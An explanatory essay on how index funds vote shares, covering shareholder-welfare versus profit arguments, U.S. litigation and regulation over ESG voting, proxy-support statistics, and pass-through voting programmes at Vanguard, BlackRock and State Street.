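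The fund's objective, though, gives little guidance on how to vote. "Match the S&P 500" doesn't determine a vote on a political-spending report or executive pay. Somebody has to make that judgment, and under current practice it is usually the manager. The view that the fund is the client only gives the decision to the fund's board; it doesn't justify leaving it to the manager. The board could write a voting objective into the fund's documents, ask investors for their views or tell the manager to stay out of the matter. Fisch and Schwartz's argument is more persuasive when addressed to boards and regulators than when read as a finding that managers are in breach today.

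A manager could also reply that it votes on every proposal, including those on climate and diversity, solely by the proposal's effect on the value of the fund, so it doesn't need to know anyone's values. To answer this, Fisch and Schwartz would need evidence as well as legal argument to show that the financial effect is often too small or uncertain to decide the vote, or that some savers would accept a lower return for the sake of something else.

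The cost of asking also matters, because the proposed duty requires only a reasonable effort. When the SEC asked in 1977 whether funds should poll their investors or pass votes through to them, almost everyone who responded opposed the idea, saying that it was technologically difficult and that investors wouldn't be interested. The technology is now cheap. If courts or regulators ever accept that managers have a duty to ask, managers will find it harder to claim that not asking was reasonable as the cost of learning what savers think falls further.

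## The dispute over ESG votes: financial return or wider values

People disagree about how funds should vote on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, and most hold one of four positions. Some want votes to serve only financial return. Others want votes to serve investors' welfare, which includes what investors care about besides money. A third group wants a fund that owns the whole market to oppose harms that one company imposes on the others. A fourth wants fund managers to leave social questions to legislatures. An AI system could follow any of these positions, but they can lead to opposite votes on the same proposal.

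Suppose a company earns an extra $100 million by polluting legally, and the pollution does $120 million of damage to other people. A shareholder submits a proposal for the company to stop.

### Financial return only

The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known case for profit in a 1970 magazine article. He argued that executives work for a company's owners and should do what the owners want, which is generally to make as much money as possible within the law and ordinary ethical custom. Owners with other concerns can spend their own money on them. On this view, the fund should vote to let the company keep polluting, and savers who object can give their share of the profit to an environmental charity.

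This argument is stronger for a fund with a million investors than for a company with ten owners, because a higher return is the one goal that nearly all the investors share. Returns are also easier to check than progress on ethical goals. A manager who is allowed to give up returns for ethical goals can use those goals to excuse poor results, and can use other people's shares to promote their own politics.

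Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, accept that this danger is real but reject Friedman's conclusion. Friedman's division of labour works well for corporate donations, because shareholders can give the money away just as easily themselves, but not when the profit and the harm come from the same activity. Shareholders who worry about mass shootings could spend Walmart's profits from high-capacity gun magazines on campaigns for gun control, but it may be more effective for Walmart not to sell the magazines. In the pollution example, shareholders who gave away all $100 million would still be $20 million short of compensating the victims.

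### The welfare argument in numbers

Hart and Zingales propose that companies and asset managers serve shareholders' welfare instead of market value. Many people pay extra for electric cars or free-range chicken. If someone would spend $100 to prevent $120 of pollution damage, Hart and Zingales see no reason why that person would want a company they own to do otherwise.

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, built a mathematical model of such votes. Each investor gives other people's gains and losses a weight, λ, between 0 and 1. Someone with a weight of 0 is entirely selfish, and someone with a weight of 1 cares as much about a stranger's dollar as their own. Investors vote as if their own vote will decide the result, since that is the only case in which it matters. If an investor owns a fraction *s* of the company, stopping the pollution costs the company *d*, and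 the pollution does harm *h*, the investor votes to stop when:

−*sd* + λ[*h* − (1 − *s*)*d*] > 0

The first term is the investor's own loss. The bracket contains everyone else's net gain, which is the harm avoided minus the other shareholders' losses.

An investor who owns one millionth of the company would lose $100 if it stopped polluting. Everyone else would gain about $20 million in total, because they would avoid $120 million of harm while the other shareholders would lose almost $100 million. The investor therefore votes to stop if λ is above $100 divided by $20 million, or 0.000005, which means valuing a stranger's dollar at more than a two-thousandth of a cent. A sole owner would lose the full $100 million, so λ would have to be above 0.83.

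Broccardo and colleagues apply the model to a decision that DuPont made in 1984. The company could have burned a toxic chemical for $19 million, but it polluted the Ohio River instead, at a social cost of $350 million. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of DuPont, so burning the chemical would have cost them $3.8 million, and they would have needed a weight of about 0.01 to favour it. (There is no evidence that the family took part in the decision.) An investor with $500,000 spread across the American market would have lost 19 cents and needed a weight of about 0.0000000006. The figure printed in the paper is a hundred times larger, apparently by mistake.

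In Broccardo and colleagues' model, if most investors care about others even slightly, a majority vote produces the outcome with the greatest total benefit. Once the majority has decided, every shareholder pays, as with a tax, so nobody can leave the cost to others. Selling a polluter's shares is less effective because investors who don't mind the pollution can buy them. Broccardo and colleagues cite a study that found divestment from apartheid South Africa had no effect on South African companies' share prices.

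### Where the welfare result fails

The threshold is tiny only if small shareholders consider the whole social gain. In 2017, Hart and Zingales assumed instead that people feel responsible only in proportion to their stake, so that social concerns would not overwhelm profit for small shareholders. The owner of one millionth of the company then weighs a millionth of the $100 loss against a millionth of the $120 of damage, so the threshold is 0.83, the same as for a sole owner. The 2022 model drops this assumption as ad hoc, which lowers the small shareholder's threshold in the pollution example more than 160,000-fold.

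The later assumption is more logical, since a deciding vote would prevent all the damage. But people may not think that way. The model also assumes that an investor's concern grows in proportion to the benefit, and Broccardo and colleagues acknowledge experimental evidence that it may not. Someone who would give up $20 for a good cause of any size would vote to keep polluting if stopping cost them $100, even if stopping would benefit others by $20 million.

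Low thresholds also make factual errors more serious. Suppose the pollution did only $80 million of damage, so that stopping it would waste $20 million overall. An investor who counted everyone's gains and losses would vote to let it continue. But an investor who overlooked the other shareholders' losses would vote to stop it at any weight above 0.00000125. The model partly avoids this problem by assuming that everyone knows the cost and the harm. In practice, companies know more than their shareholders and may have reasons not to share what they know. An AI system could estimate both figures, but its estimates would then effectively decide the vote, because a voter who believes that the harm exceeds the cost needs almost no concern for others to vote to stop the pollution.

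The vote also depends on whom investors care about. Broccardo and colleagues count everyone the pollution affects worldwide. If investors cared only about their compatriots, and only a tenth of the $120 million in damage happened at home, they would compare $12 million of harm with a $100 million loss to shareholders. If those shareholders were also compatriots, investors would not vote to stop the pollution, however much weight they gave to their compatriots' welfare.

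The result is less secure for a voting policy than for a single vote. Broccardo and colleagues value the American stock market at $48 trillion, so a saver with $50,000 in an index fund owns about a billionth of it and would lose ten cents in the pollution example. A policy covering every company might lower share values by 5% and cost the saver $2,500. In the model, the larger loss doesn't change the saver's choice, because the benefit to others grows in proportion. But if each dollar lost hurts more as savings shrink, the saver could support every proposal on its own and still reject the policy. Broccardo and colleagues therefore expect institutions that choose a policy to be less environmentally ambitious than would be best for society.

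The model also treats the vote as binding, but most shareholder proposals are advisory. A company that stops polluting may lose business to a dirtier competitor. Hart and Zingales show that a buyer could also take over the cleaner company and resume polluting, even if most shareholders would have voted against it. American law now makes such bids harder.

Hart and Zingales admit that if shareholders' social preferences differ enough, market value might still be the best practical goal, because voting may not combine those preferences sensibly. They can't rule this out, but want evidence before accepting it. Their argument gives managers a good reason to find out what investors want, but doesn't justify guessing.

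### Owning the whole market

Some investors reach similar conclusions without appealing to altruism. A "universal owner", an investor with shares in nearly every company, loses money when one company harms another. If $110 million of the $120 million in damage falls on other companies in the fund, through spoiled crops or higher insurance costs, the fund loses $10 million overall from the pollution and should vote to stop it. American workplace pensions can defend this reasoning more easily in law, because their fiduciaries must vote for members' financial benefit.

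But it covers only harm that reaches the portfolio. If $30 million of the damage falls on other companies and $90 million on people's health, the fund comes out $70 million ahead and should vote for the pollution. Broccardo and colleagues leave these links between companies out of their model because they want to study harm that also affects people who own no shares.

A universal owner can also profit by harming customers. If competing companies all cut production and raise prices, their shared owner earns more. Hart and Zingales warned in 2017 that managers serving diversified shareholders might exploit this joint monopoly power without a formal agreement, beyond the reach of antitrust law. Savers would pay the higher prices too, since people who own shares in a coal company also buy electricity.

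The argument doesn't suit every fund a manager runs either. A fund that owns only energy companies bears the full cost of a cleaner energy industry and gets little of the benefit to farms and insurers. A manager that votes all its funds' shares the same way, for the good of the whole market, would make the energy fund's investors subsidise investors in its other funds.

### Leaving social questions to legislatures

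Each adult has one vote in an election, but votes in a company depend on shares, so wealthy people have more say and people without savings have none, even if they live beside the polluting factory. A legislature also has a mandate from the public, which a fund manager lacks, and it could solve the pollution problem in the example without relying on altruism. If it taxed the company $120 million for the damage, polluting would lose money, and even entirely selfish shareholders would vote to stop.

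Hart and Zingales reply that the political process often works badly and that some goals, such as treating workers with dignity, are hard to write into law. They add that the Supreme Court has made it very difficult for American legislatures to restrict gun ownership or corporate political spending. A constitutional right to own a gun limits the government, but it doesn't oblige Walmart's owners to sell ammunition magazines. The reply seems weaker when a legislature has debated a measure and rejected it, because shareholders would be overruling a public decision with votes that depend on wealth.

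The argument for deferring to legislatures is weakest for political spending, because companies spend the money to influence the legislators who would have to regulate it. Shareholders therefore have a good reason to ask for disclosure themselves. Even on other issues, a fund that wants to stay out of the dispute has no neutral way to vote, because abstaining can also change the result.

### Executive Order 14366 and the proxy advisors

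On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an order that puts the federal government on the side of financial return. The order, *Protecting American Investors From Foreign-Owned and Politically-Motivated Proxy Advisors* (Federal Register, 2025), describes ISS and Glass Lewis as foreign-owned. Lux and colleagues explain that Deutsche Börse, a German stock exchange company, owns ISS, and a Canadian private equity firm owns Glass Lewis.

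According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the order directs the SEC's chairman to review the rules on proxy advisors that involve ESG or diversity, and the rules on shareholder proposals, and to revise or rescind them as appropriate. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the order also gives tasks to the Labor Department and the Federal Trade Commission and treats investor returns as the only proper priority for voting advice.

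The order instructs agencies and doesn't itself change managers' duties, so its effect depends on what the agencies do. The SEC's move to rescind the shareholder-proposal rule and its December 2026 guidance for managers both fit the order, but the order may not have caused them. In February 2025, ten months before Trump signed the order, the SEC had already made it easier for companies to exclude shareholder proposals.

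Some states have also acted against the advisors. A 2025 Texas law requires them to disclose when they base a recommendation on anything other than shareholders' financial interest. ISS and Glass Lewis challenged it, and in August 2025 a federal judge temporarily stopped Texas from enforcing it against them. Florida's attorney general sued both firms that November under the state's consumer-protection and antitrust laws.

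### The states' case over coal

In November 2024, eleven states led by Texas sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, accusing them of using their shares in coal companies to reduce coal production. According to the Climate Litigation Database's summary of *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc.*, the states allege that the managers broke antitrust law by acting together. They also allege that BlackRock deceived investors by promising to run funds without an ESG label solely for shareholder value while using all its holdings to promote climate goals.

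These claims are hard to reconcile. According to Claims Journal (2025), the states say the managers profited when energy prices soared. If so, limiting coal production may have raised the funds' returns, at least on their coal shares. A manager that votes only for financial return can therefore still break antitrust law. The managers called the states' legal theories "half-baked and untested," according to Reuters' *BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street ask court to dismiss US antitrust lawsuit*.

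On August 1, 2025, Judge Kernodle allowed most of the case, by then brought by thirteen states, to proceed. MLex, a news service, reports that the three managers together owned roughly 24% to 34% of most of the nine coal companies, and that the judge found it plausible that the managers could influence them. Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025) lists the conduct he relied on: the managers had joined climate alliances, made similar public commitments, met with coal companies' management and voted alike on disclosure. He ruled only that the allegations could support a case, so the states still have to prove them.

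Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. For five years, it must vote its American funds' shares solely to seek "the best long-term investment returns for investors in each fund". It also agreed not to press any company to take particular steps to reduce carbon emissions, and to make reasonable efforts to offer its investors a choice over voting. The first two promises could conflict. If Vanguard concluded that lower emissions at one company would raise the return of a whole-market fund, it could not press the company to cut them.

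BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the case. In March 2026 they asked the judge to rule for them on part of it, arguing that claims based on electricity buyers are too far removed from coal, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*. The states replied in April that only Iowa and Nebraska were seeking damages for indirect purchasers, as MLex's *State plaintiffs oppose judgment in US ESG antitrust litigation* (2026) reports. That reply is the latest entry in the Climate Litigation Database, which lists no ruling on the request and no trial.

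BlackRock has largely repaired its relationship with Texas's leaders. A 2021 state law bars public bodies from contracting with companies that divest from fossil fuels, and Texas put BlackRock on a blacklist. The state removed it in 2025, after the big asset managers had retreated from climate alliances. In May 2026, BlackRock's chief executive appeared with the governor to announce a $30 million gift for training electricians (Bernd, 2026, *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid*).

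### European clients push the other way

Some European pension schemes have left American managers because they wanted more attention to sustainability. In early 2025, the People's Pension, a British workplace scheme, moved £28 billion away from State Street. Later that year, the Dutch healthcare workers' scheme PFZW withdrew about €14 billion from BlackRock.

Bernd puts BlackRock's assets at more than $15 trillion, so the Dutch withdrawal was about a thousandth of the total. That may explain why American pressure has had more visible effects, although a manager can't ignore the risk that other clients will follow. These withdrawals also show that a large client such as a pension scheme can negotiate over voting or take its billions elsewhere, while ordinary savers usually have to accept the manager their scheme has chosen.

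### What support rates can and can't reveal

Support for environmental and social proposals at large and medium-sized American companies fell from 18.8% in 2023 to 15.2% in 2024 and 11.6% in 2025, according to Stewart's (2026) *US Proxy-Voting Trends*, an analysis for the research firm Morningstar. Support for governance proposals was 29.1% in both 2023 and 2025. The decline does not necessarily mean that investors stopped caring about environmental and social issues.

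But average support depends on who owns the shares. Stewart compares different groups' support for all types of shareholder proposal:

| Voters | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard | about 9% | 7.5% |
| 40 smaller American managers | 38.2% | 28.8% |
| American sustainable funds | 41.2% | 36.9% |
| Eight European managers | 60.3% | 46.7% |
| All shares voted | 22.9% | 19.7% |

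The three largest managers hold so many shares that they pull average support far below that at most other firms. Comparing groups within the same year is more informative than comparing years, because the groups voted on broadly the same proposals. In 2025, the European managers were about six times as likely to support a proposal as the three largest managers, all American. Even this comparison reflects managers' policies, since few of the savers whose money they invest had any say in the votes.

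The fall in support among sustainable funds and European managers suggests that the proposals themselves had changed. These voters had less reason to abandon environmental and social goals, though political pressure may have affected some of them too. As companies disclose more, the easier requests disappear, and the remaining ones may go further than investors think reasonable. The environmental and social category also includes proposals from critics of ESG, and these usually get very little support.

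Randall reports that Broadridge's measure of average support for shareholder proposals rose from 24.3% in 2025 to 27.9% in 2026, while the number of environmental and social proposals that came to a vote fell by 47%. EconoTimes' *Political Spending Disclosure Proposals Draw 42% Support in Broadridge Data* (2026) adds that the average was 40.1% in 2021.

A change in the mix of proposals could produce the whole increase. Suppose shareholders vote on 100 environmental and social proposals, which average 12% support, and 100 governance proposals, which average 36%. The overall average is 24%. If half the environmental and social proposals disappear the next year and everyone votes as before, the average rises to 28%. The figures are invented, but this four-point increase is about as large as the one Broadridge found.

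Companies and the SEC strongly influence which shareholder proposals never reach a vote. Companies used to ask the SEC's staff for assurance that they would not object to leaving a proposal off the ballot. In February 2025, new guidance let companies exclude more proposals, and the number that came to a vote in Stewart's sample fell by 27% that year. In November 2025, the SEC stopped giving its opinion on most exclusions. EconoTimes reports that the data firm ISS STOXX believes this encouraged companies and shareholders to negotiate privately. Private deals may lower average support by removing the proposals most likely to win, while exclusions may raise it by removing weak ones.

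The counts also differ. ISS STOXX found that the number of environmental and social proposals on ballots fell by 32%, from 239 to 162, while Broadridge found a 47% fall. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that average support for all proposals rose by only one percentage point. Broadridge uses data on shares held through brokers and banks, whereas the Conference Board uses the results that Russell 3000 companies publish.

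To detect a change in voters' attitudes, researchers would need to follow proposals with nearly the same wording at the same companies for several years. In the 2026 figures, the closest match is probably proposals on disclosing political spending, which received record average support of 42% in Broadridge's data. These proposals change little from year to year, so their record support is better evidence of a change in attitudes than the overall average, although the companies receiving them may have changed.

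## Pass-through voting: letting fund investors choose a policy

The largest American managers offer fund investors pass-through voting as a menu of ready-made policies, most of them written by proxy advisors, rather than letting them decide each ballot item themselves. More than half a million investors, about 2% of those eligible, made a choice in Vanguard's programme in 2026.

### How a choice becomes a vote

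Take the saver with $50,000 in an index fund. If it is one of the 32 funds in Vanguard's programme, the saver can pick one of five policies:

- **The fund's own policy**, which Vanguard's stewardship team applies.
- **Board-aligned**, which follows the recommendations of each company's board.
- **Glass Lewis ESG**, which favours disclosing and reducing environmental, social and governance risks.
- **Egan-Jones Wealth-Focused**, from a smaller proxy advisor, which rejects environmental, social and political proposals unless they directly add value at the company concerned.
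- **Mirror voting**, which copies the company's other shareholders.

Suppose the fund owns 10 million shares of a company, and the saver's stake in the fund corresponds to five of them. If the saver picks the Glass Lewis ESG policy, the fund votes those five shares as the policy directs, together with the shares of everyone else who picked it. It votes the remaining shares under the other policies, so one fund can vote both for and against the same proposal. The saver never sees a ballot, and a choice made after a meeting's record date, the day that determines who may vote, doesn't apply to that meeting.

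If the saver does nothing, Vanguard votes the five shares under the fund's own policy. BlackRock and State Street also default to their own policies. Because so few people choose a policy, the funds cast nearly all their votes under these defaults.

Signing up is easiest for people with a Vanguard account, who can choose a policy there. Those who hold Vanguard funds through another broker used to get an email or postcard directing them to a separate website. In March, Vanguard (2026) added its programme to ProxyVote.com, the site Broadridge runs for voting shares. The employer or whoever else runs a workplace retirement plan can choose one policy for everyone or let the members choose. If one policy is chosen for everyone, a worker's savings can count as "participating" even if the worker has never heard of the programme.

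### Three managers, three menus

*The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution* (Brav, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the programmes of the three largest index managers. The table uses its figures, except for a more recent total for Vanguard's assets.

| Manager | Who can choose | Policies besides the manager's own | Index-fund assets covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | Individuals, financial advisers and retirement plans | 4 | about $4 trillion |
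| BlackRock | Institutions since 2022, some individuals since 2024 | 16 for institutions, 7 for individuals | $3.65 trillion |
| State Street | Institutions, and individuals since 2023 | 11 | $1.9 trillion |

BlackRock's clients have chosen a policy for $812 billion, or 22% of the eligible assets, compared with just under 4% at Vanguard. Most of BlackRock's clients are institutions, which have staff to study voting policies and enough money at stake to make it worthwhile. Some can also have BlackRock apply their own policy. Vanguard mainly serves individuals, so its programme is the better test of whether ordinary savers want a choice.

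BlackRock's longer menu suits more kinds of client, with separate policies for Catholic investors, public pension funds and union pension funds. But Brav and colleagues doubt that many individuals would read sixteen policies. They also point out that the same few proxy advisors supply all three menus. A saver who rejects the fund manager's policy will therefore usually get one written by a proxy advisor.

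### Who takes part at Vanguard

The programme grew quickly in 2026. Vanguard's annual report, *How Investors Vote* (2026), lists 507,000 participating investors with $151 billion, up from 82,000 with $9 billion a year earlier. Most of this growth came from opening the programme to more funds. During the 2025 voting season it covered eight funds with about $268 billion, and participants held roughly 2.8% of that. A year later it covered about $4 trillion, and their share had risen only to 3.8%. Participation was even lower by number of investors, at about 2.3% of the nearly 22 million who were eligible according to Vanguard.

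Participants' choices have also changed:

| Policy | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board-aligned | 17% | 30% | 24% | 38% |
| The funds' own | 36% | 43% | 35% | 28% |
| Egan-Jones Wealth-Focused | not offered | not offered | 23% | 22% |
| Glass Lewis ESG | 45% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Mirror voting (before 2025, not voting) | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

These are percentages of participating assets, so an investor with $1 million counts a hundred times as much as one with $10,000. They are also a poor measure of trends in opinion, because the set of funds kept changing. In 2025, participants in Vanguard's ESG fund chose the Glass Lewis ESG policy for 80% of their assets. That fund fell from roughly a tenth of the programme's assets in 2024 to well under 1% in 2026, a drop that would have lowered the ESG policy's share even if nobody had changed their mind.

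The rise of the board-aligned policy may have more to do with employers than with savers. Nearly 80 retirement plan sponsors took part in 2026 on behalf of more than a million plan members. Vanguard's count of 507,000 participants can't include all those members individually, but the $151 billion in participating assets presumably includes their savings. Assets per participant rose from about $110,000 in 2025 to about $300,000 in 2026, which suggests that some very large accounts had joined. Brav and colleagues had already suggested, calling the thought cynical, that the policy might be popular in one large fund because companies chose it for their employees' plans. Executives may well prefer a policy that always sides with boards. The 2026 figures fit this explanation but don't prove it.

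Participants probably differ from other savers. In the 2024 pilot, nearly 5% of investors with accounts at Vanguard itself took part, compared with 1.7% of those who held the funds through other firms. In October, Vanguard (2025) expected the rate among its direct clients to pass 10%. Among direct clients, 38% of those under 30 chose the ESG policy in 2026, compared with 16% of those aged 62 to 80. Segal (2026), in *Vanguard Finds Younger Investors Choose ESG Voting Policy at Twice the Rate*, reports that women chose ESG-focused policies at significantly higher rates than men. Younger savers usually have less money, so their views have little influence on figures weighted by assets.

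People who are content with the default also have little reason to sign up to choose a policy. Vanguard reported that 65% of participants in 2025 chose something other than the funds' own policy. By assets, the figure for 2026 is about 72%. We can't conclude from this that 72% of all Vanguard's investors disagree with its policy, or assume that the other 21 million agree with it. Most have probably never compared the policies.

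### What savers get when they pick a policy

Brav and colleagues used Vanguard's public voting records for the first detailed study of such a programme. For eight funds, they downloaded Vanguard's votes under each policy on every ballot item. They matched these with ISS's records and with the funds' regulatory filings, which show how many shares Vanguard voted under each policy. This let them calculate what proportion of the shares participants held. If 0.70% of all the shares followed the board-aligned policy, and 24% of participating assets were on that policy, participants held about 2.9% of the shares. The same calculation for the other policies gives similar results.

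The next table shows how often votes under each policy differed from Vanguard's own across the 12,769 ballot items from July 2024 to June 2025.

| Ballot item | Number | Board-aligned | Egan-Jones | Glass Lewis ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electing directors | 9,134 | 0.6% | 1.4% | 23.9% |
| Say-on-pay | 1,181 | 1.6% | 25.7% | 49.4% |
| Ratifying auditors | 1,245 | 0% | 0.3% | 43.9% |
| Shareholder proposals: environmental | 49 | 0% | 0% | 65.3% |
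| Shareholder proposals: social | 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 48.0% |
| Shareholder proposals: governance | 157 | 19.1% | 50.3% | 58.6% |
| All items | 12,769 | 1.1% | 4.7% | 28.3% |

The board-aligned policy and Vanguard's own policy agree on almost 99% of items. In 2026, the two together held 66% of participating assets, which belong to investors who chose a policy. They differed more often when ISS opposed the board, on 9.9% of those items.

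The policies offer less choice than they seem to on environmental and social proposals, the issues that started the argument over fund voting. Vanguard sided with the board on all 49 environmental proposals and on 99 of the 100 social ones, and Egan-Jones's policy led to almost exactly the same votes. The Glass Lewis ESG policy is the only option for a saver who wants to support some environmental proposals, but choosing it means accepting its positions on other issues too. For example, it opposes an auditor that has clearly served a company for 20 years or more, which explains much of the disagreement over auditors. Bundling so many issues into one choice can also distort the result when a fund adds up its investors' choices.

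A saver couldn't fully predict the votes by reading the policy beforehand. Glass Lewis's ESG policy and its standard policy led to different votes on 1,014 directors. Brav and colleagues found a reason in the ESG guidelines for 664 of them, such as long service, a board with too few women or the lack of a net-zero target, but found none for the other 350. Egan-Jones's guidelines are vaguer about pay, which they leave to a private formula. The results look sensible, though, since its policy was 11 percentage points more likely to oppose pay plans at companies where the chief executive's pay was unusually high for the company's size, performance and industry.

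Egan-Jones's policy is also tougher on companies than savers might expect from its promise to reject political and social agendas. It supports certain shareholder rights, such as electing the whole board every year, whatever reasons the company gives for refusing them. Someone who picks the policy to stop votes on climate change will also vote against about a quarter of executive pay plans.

### The results that wider use would have changed

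So few people take part that the programme has almost no effect on results. To see what would happen if all of Vanguard's fund investors chose a policy, Brav and colleagues looked at 132 votes in the 2025 season in which support was between 40% and 60%. They assumed that the investors would choose policies in the same proportions as participants had that year.

The say-on-pay vote at CoStar, a property data company, illustrates the calculation. The resolution passed with 53.8% support, and Vanguard's funds voted about 66.5 million shares in favour. The Egan-Jones and Glass Lewis ESG policies, which had 23% and 18% of participating assets, both opposed it. Applied to Vanguard's shares, that combined 41% would have switched about 27 million votes from for to against. Since about 377 million votes were cast, support would have fallen by roughly seven percentage points to 46.5%, and the resolution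 would have failed.

Fourteen of the 132 results would have changed. Five companies, including CoStar and Kohl's, would have lost say-on-pay votes that they won. Shareholders at eBay, Booking Holdings and two other companies would have passed proposals to make it easier to call special meetings. Two directors who narrowly missed a majority would have received one.

In 2024, by contrast, the change would have helped management. Vanguard had supported two Tesla proposals that narrowly passed, one to decide more matters by simple majority and one to elect all directors every year. Brav and colleagues calculate that both would have failed if Vanguard's investors had chosen their own policies, because many participants that year picked the board-aligned policy. Pass-through voting therefore has no fixed political direction, since it weakens whichever side the fund manager supports.

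The Tesla result depends heavily on Brav and colleagues' assumption that 36% of Vanguard's shares would have stopped supporting the proposals. According to Vanguard's published figures for 2024, 30% of participating assets were on the board-aligned policy and 2% were on not voting. If 32% of the shares had stopped supporting the proposals, the first would have ended in almost an exact tie and the second would have passed. The 2025 results are less sensitive to how investors divide. At least ten of the fourteen would still change if Vanguard's investors divided as they did in 2026, with fewer on the ESG policy and more on the board-aligned one.

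There is less reason to assume that everyone would choose a policy and make the same choices as the first few percent. Vanguard plans to open the programme to all its American stock index funds in 2027, but eligible investors won't necessarily choose a policy. Investors have already picked policies for another $120 billion in funds due to join, which is encouraging for Vanguard but small compared with the $4 trillion already covered.

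None of the sixteen results concerns an environmental or social proposal. Such proposals averaged under 12% support in 2025. Vanguard's funds cast about 18% of the votes at CoStar. With a similar share elsewhere, they could not get an average environmental proposal passed even if every Vanguard investor switched to supporting it. Disputes over ESG created the demand for pass-through voting, but for now it would mostly affect votes on pay, directors and shareholders' rights.

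### When choice makes savers worse off

Giving savers a choice could hurt them if the manager knows more than they do. *Voting Choice* (Malenko and Malenko, 2023) presents a mathematical model of when this happens.

In the basic version of the model, one fund owns a whole company on behalf of an odd number of investors with equal stakes. A proposal is equally likely to raise or lower the value of each stake by 1. Each investor also has a personal reason to like or dislike the proposal, worth *x* to them if it passes. For a climate proposal, an environmentalist might have an *x* of 0.8 and an opponent −0.8. The average *x* is zero. The investors know nothing about the proposal's financial effect. The manager has researched that effect and judges it correctly with probability *p*, but doesn't know any individual's *x*.

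If a manager who is right with probability *p* casts all the votes, a good proposal passes with probability *p* and a bad one with probability 1 − *p*. The expected gain per investor is ½*p* − ½(1 − *p*), or *p* − ½. If the manager is right 75% of the time, the gain is 0.25.

Now suppose investors may keep their votes. An investor's decision matters only if that one vote settles the result. A supporter who keeps the vote gets *x*, since the financial effect averages out to zero. If the supporter delegates, the proposal passes only when the manager's research is favourable, which happens half the time. It is then worth 2*p* − 1 financially, plus *x*. Delegating is better when ½(2*p* − 1 + *x*) is larger than *x*. The same reasoning applies to opponents, so an investor delegates when:

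|*x*| ≤ 2*p* − 1

With a manager who is right 75% of the time, the cutoff is 0.5. Moderates delegate, and people with strong feelings vote for themselves.

That is the best decision for each investor, but it doesn't account for the others. An investor who keeps a vote for personal reasons replaces an informed vote with an uninformed one, and everyone bears the loss. Malenko and Malenko call this the information effect, and it means that too few people delegate.

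A second effect works in the opposite direction. Delegating tends to hurt people who feel strongly enough to vote for themselves. Suppose there are three investors and a manager whose research favours the proposal. Ana mildly opposes it, Ben strongly opposes it and votes against, and Carol delegates. If Ana votes for herself, the proposal fails by two votes to one. If she delegates, it passes, and Ben is upset. The same effect appears more generally because a delegated vote changes the result only when the vote is close. If the manager casts a block of votes on one side, a close vote means that most of the people voting for themselves are on the other.

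Which effect is larger depends on how investors' opinions are spread. Malenko and Malenko give an example with five investors and a manager who is right 75% of the time. When 60% of investors are moderate enough to delegate, letting them choose gives each an expected benefit of 0.2518, slightly better than the 0.25 from leaving everything to the manager. When only 30% are moderate, choice gives 0.2411, which is worse. In their formula, the benefit from matching investors' personal views rises from about 0.03 in the first case to 0.11 in the second, but the benefit from the manager's research falls more, from about 0.22 to 0.13. Forcing everyone to vote would be much worse in both cases, with expected benefits of about 0.10 and 0.15.

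So more disagreement among savers doesn't always strengthen the case for giving them the vote. If moderates become partisans, the manager's knowledge is wasted. But choice becomes more valuable if only the people who already felt strongly come to feel more strongly, and in extreme cases even compulsory voting can be best. In the example, choice can hurt, but the differences between choice and full delegation are tiny.

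Malenko and Malenko then remove personal views from the model and make research costly. The manager's fee is a fraction of the investors' gains, so research is worthwhile for the manager only with enough votes to use it on. If investors expect others to delegate, they expect a well-informed manager and delegate too. If they expect others to keep their votes, they expect the manager to stop doing research, so they keep theirs. Either outcome can persist. When research is cheap for investors, everyone, including the manager, can be better off if all investors do their own, because many independent judgments are more accurate than one. When it is expensive, investors can get stuck doing poor research that the manager would have done better.

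AI could make research easy enough for investors to reach the good version of that outcome. But the benefit depends on investors making different mistakes. If a million savers all asked the same language model about a merger, they would have roughly one judgment between them.

Malenko and Malenko's results are a good argument against the INDEX Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in 2022 and again in 2025. It would stop passive funds with more than 1% of a company from voting on non-routine matters without their investors' instructions. In the model with free information, if investors all want the same thing, letting them choose is at least as good as either alternative because uninformed investors delegate, which a mandate would prevent them from doing.

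The results are weaker evidence against today's voluntary programmes. In the model, an investor who doesn't delegate casts an uninformed vote, while a saver at Vanguard picks a policy that a proxy advisor or a company's board has put some research into. Vanguard's stewardship team still votes more than 96% of the eligible assets, so it has almost as much reason to do research as before. The concern is more serious at BlackRock, where clients have chosen a policy for over a fifth of eligible assets. Even there, other shareholders might make up for the lost research. When a large fund's block breaks up, smaller funds have a better chance of deciding the result and more reason to study the proposal.

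A manager's reasons for offering choice also may not match savers' interests. In another version of the model, unhappy investors can leave the fund at a cost. Without choice, only those with extreme views leave, and the manager keeps a large, well-informed block of votes. Offering choice keeps the extreme investors in the fund, but it also encourages more moderate investors to take back their votes. The manager may offer choice to keep the extreme investors' money even if investors as a group end up worse off. Brav and colleagues add a political motive, since the big managers expanded choice while politicians were attacking them for their votes. Vanguard's settlement with the states now also requires it to make reasonable efforts to offer choice.

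### Standing instructions to vote with the board

Some companies offer standing voting instructions to people who own their shares directly. These work like a fund's menu with only one policy, which is to vote with the board. Exxon Mobil's programme was the first. It is free, and shareholders can leave at any time or vote differently at a particular meeting. They can also exclude contested board elections and major mergers. Exxon needed reassurance from the SEC's staff because American rules normally limit a proxy to a single annual meeting.

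The first argument for these programmes is that few individual shareholders vote, which makes it harder for companies to reach a quorum and gives institutions more influence. Exxon told the SEC's staff that individuals owned nearly 40% of its shares but only about a quarter of them voted. A shareholder who trusts the board and doesn't want to read a proxy statement every spring can now have that view counted. Joining is voluntary, and index funds already offer the same choice through their board-aligned policies.

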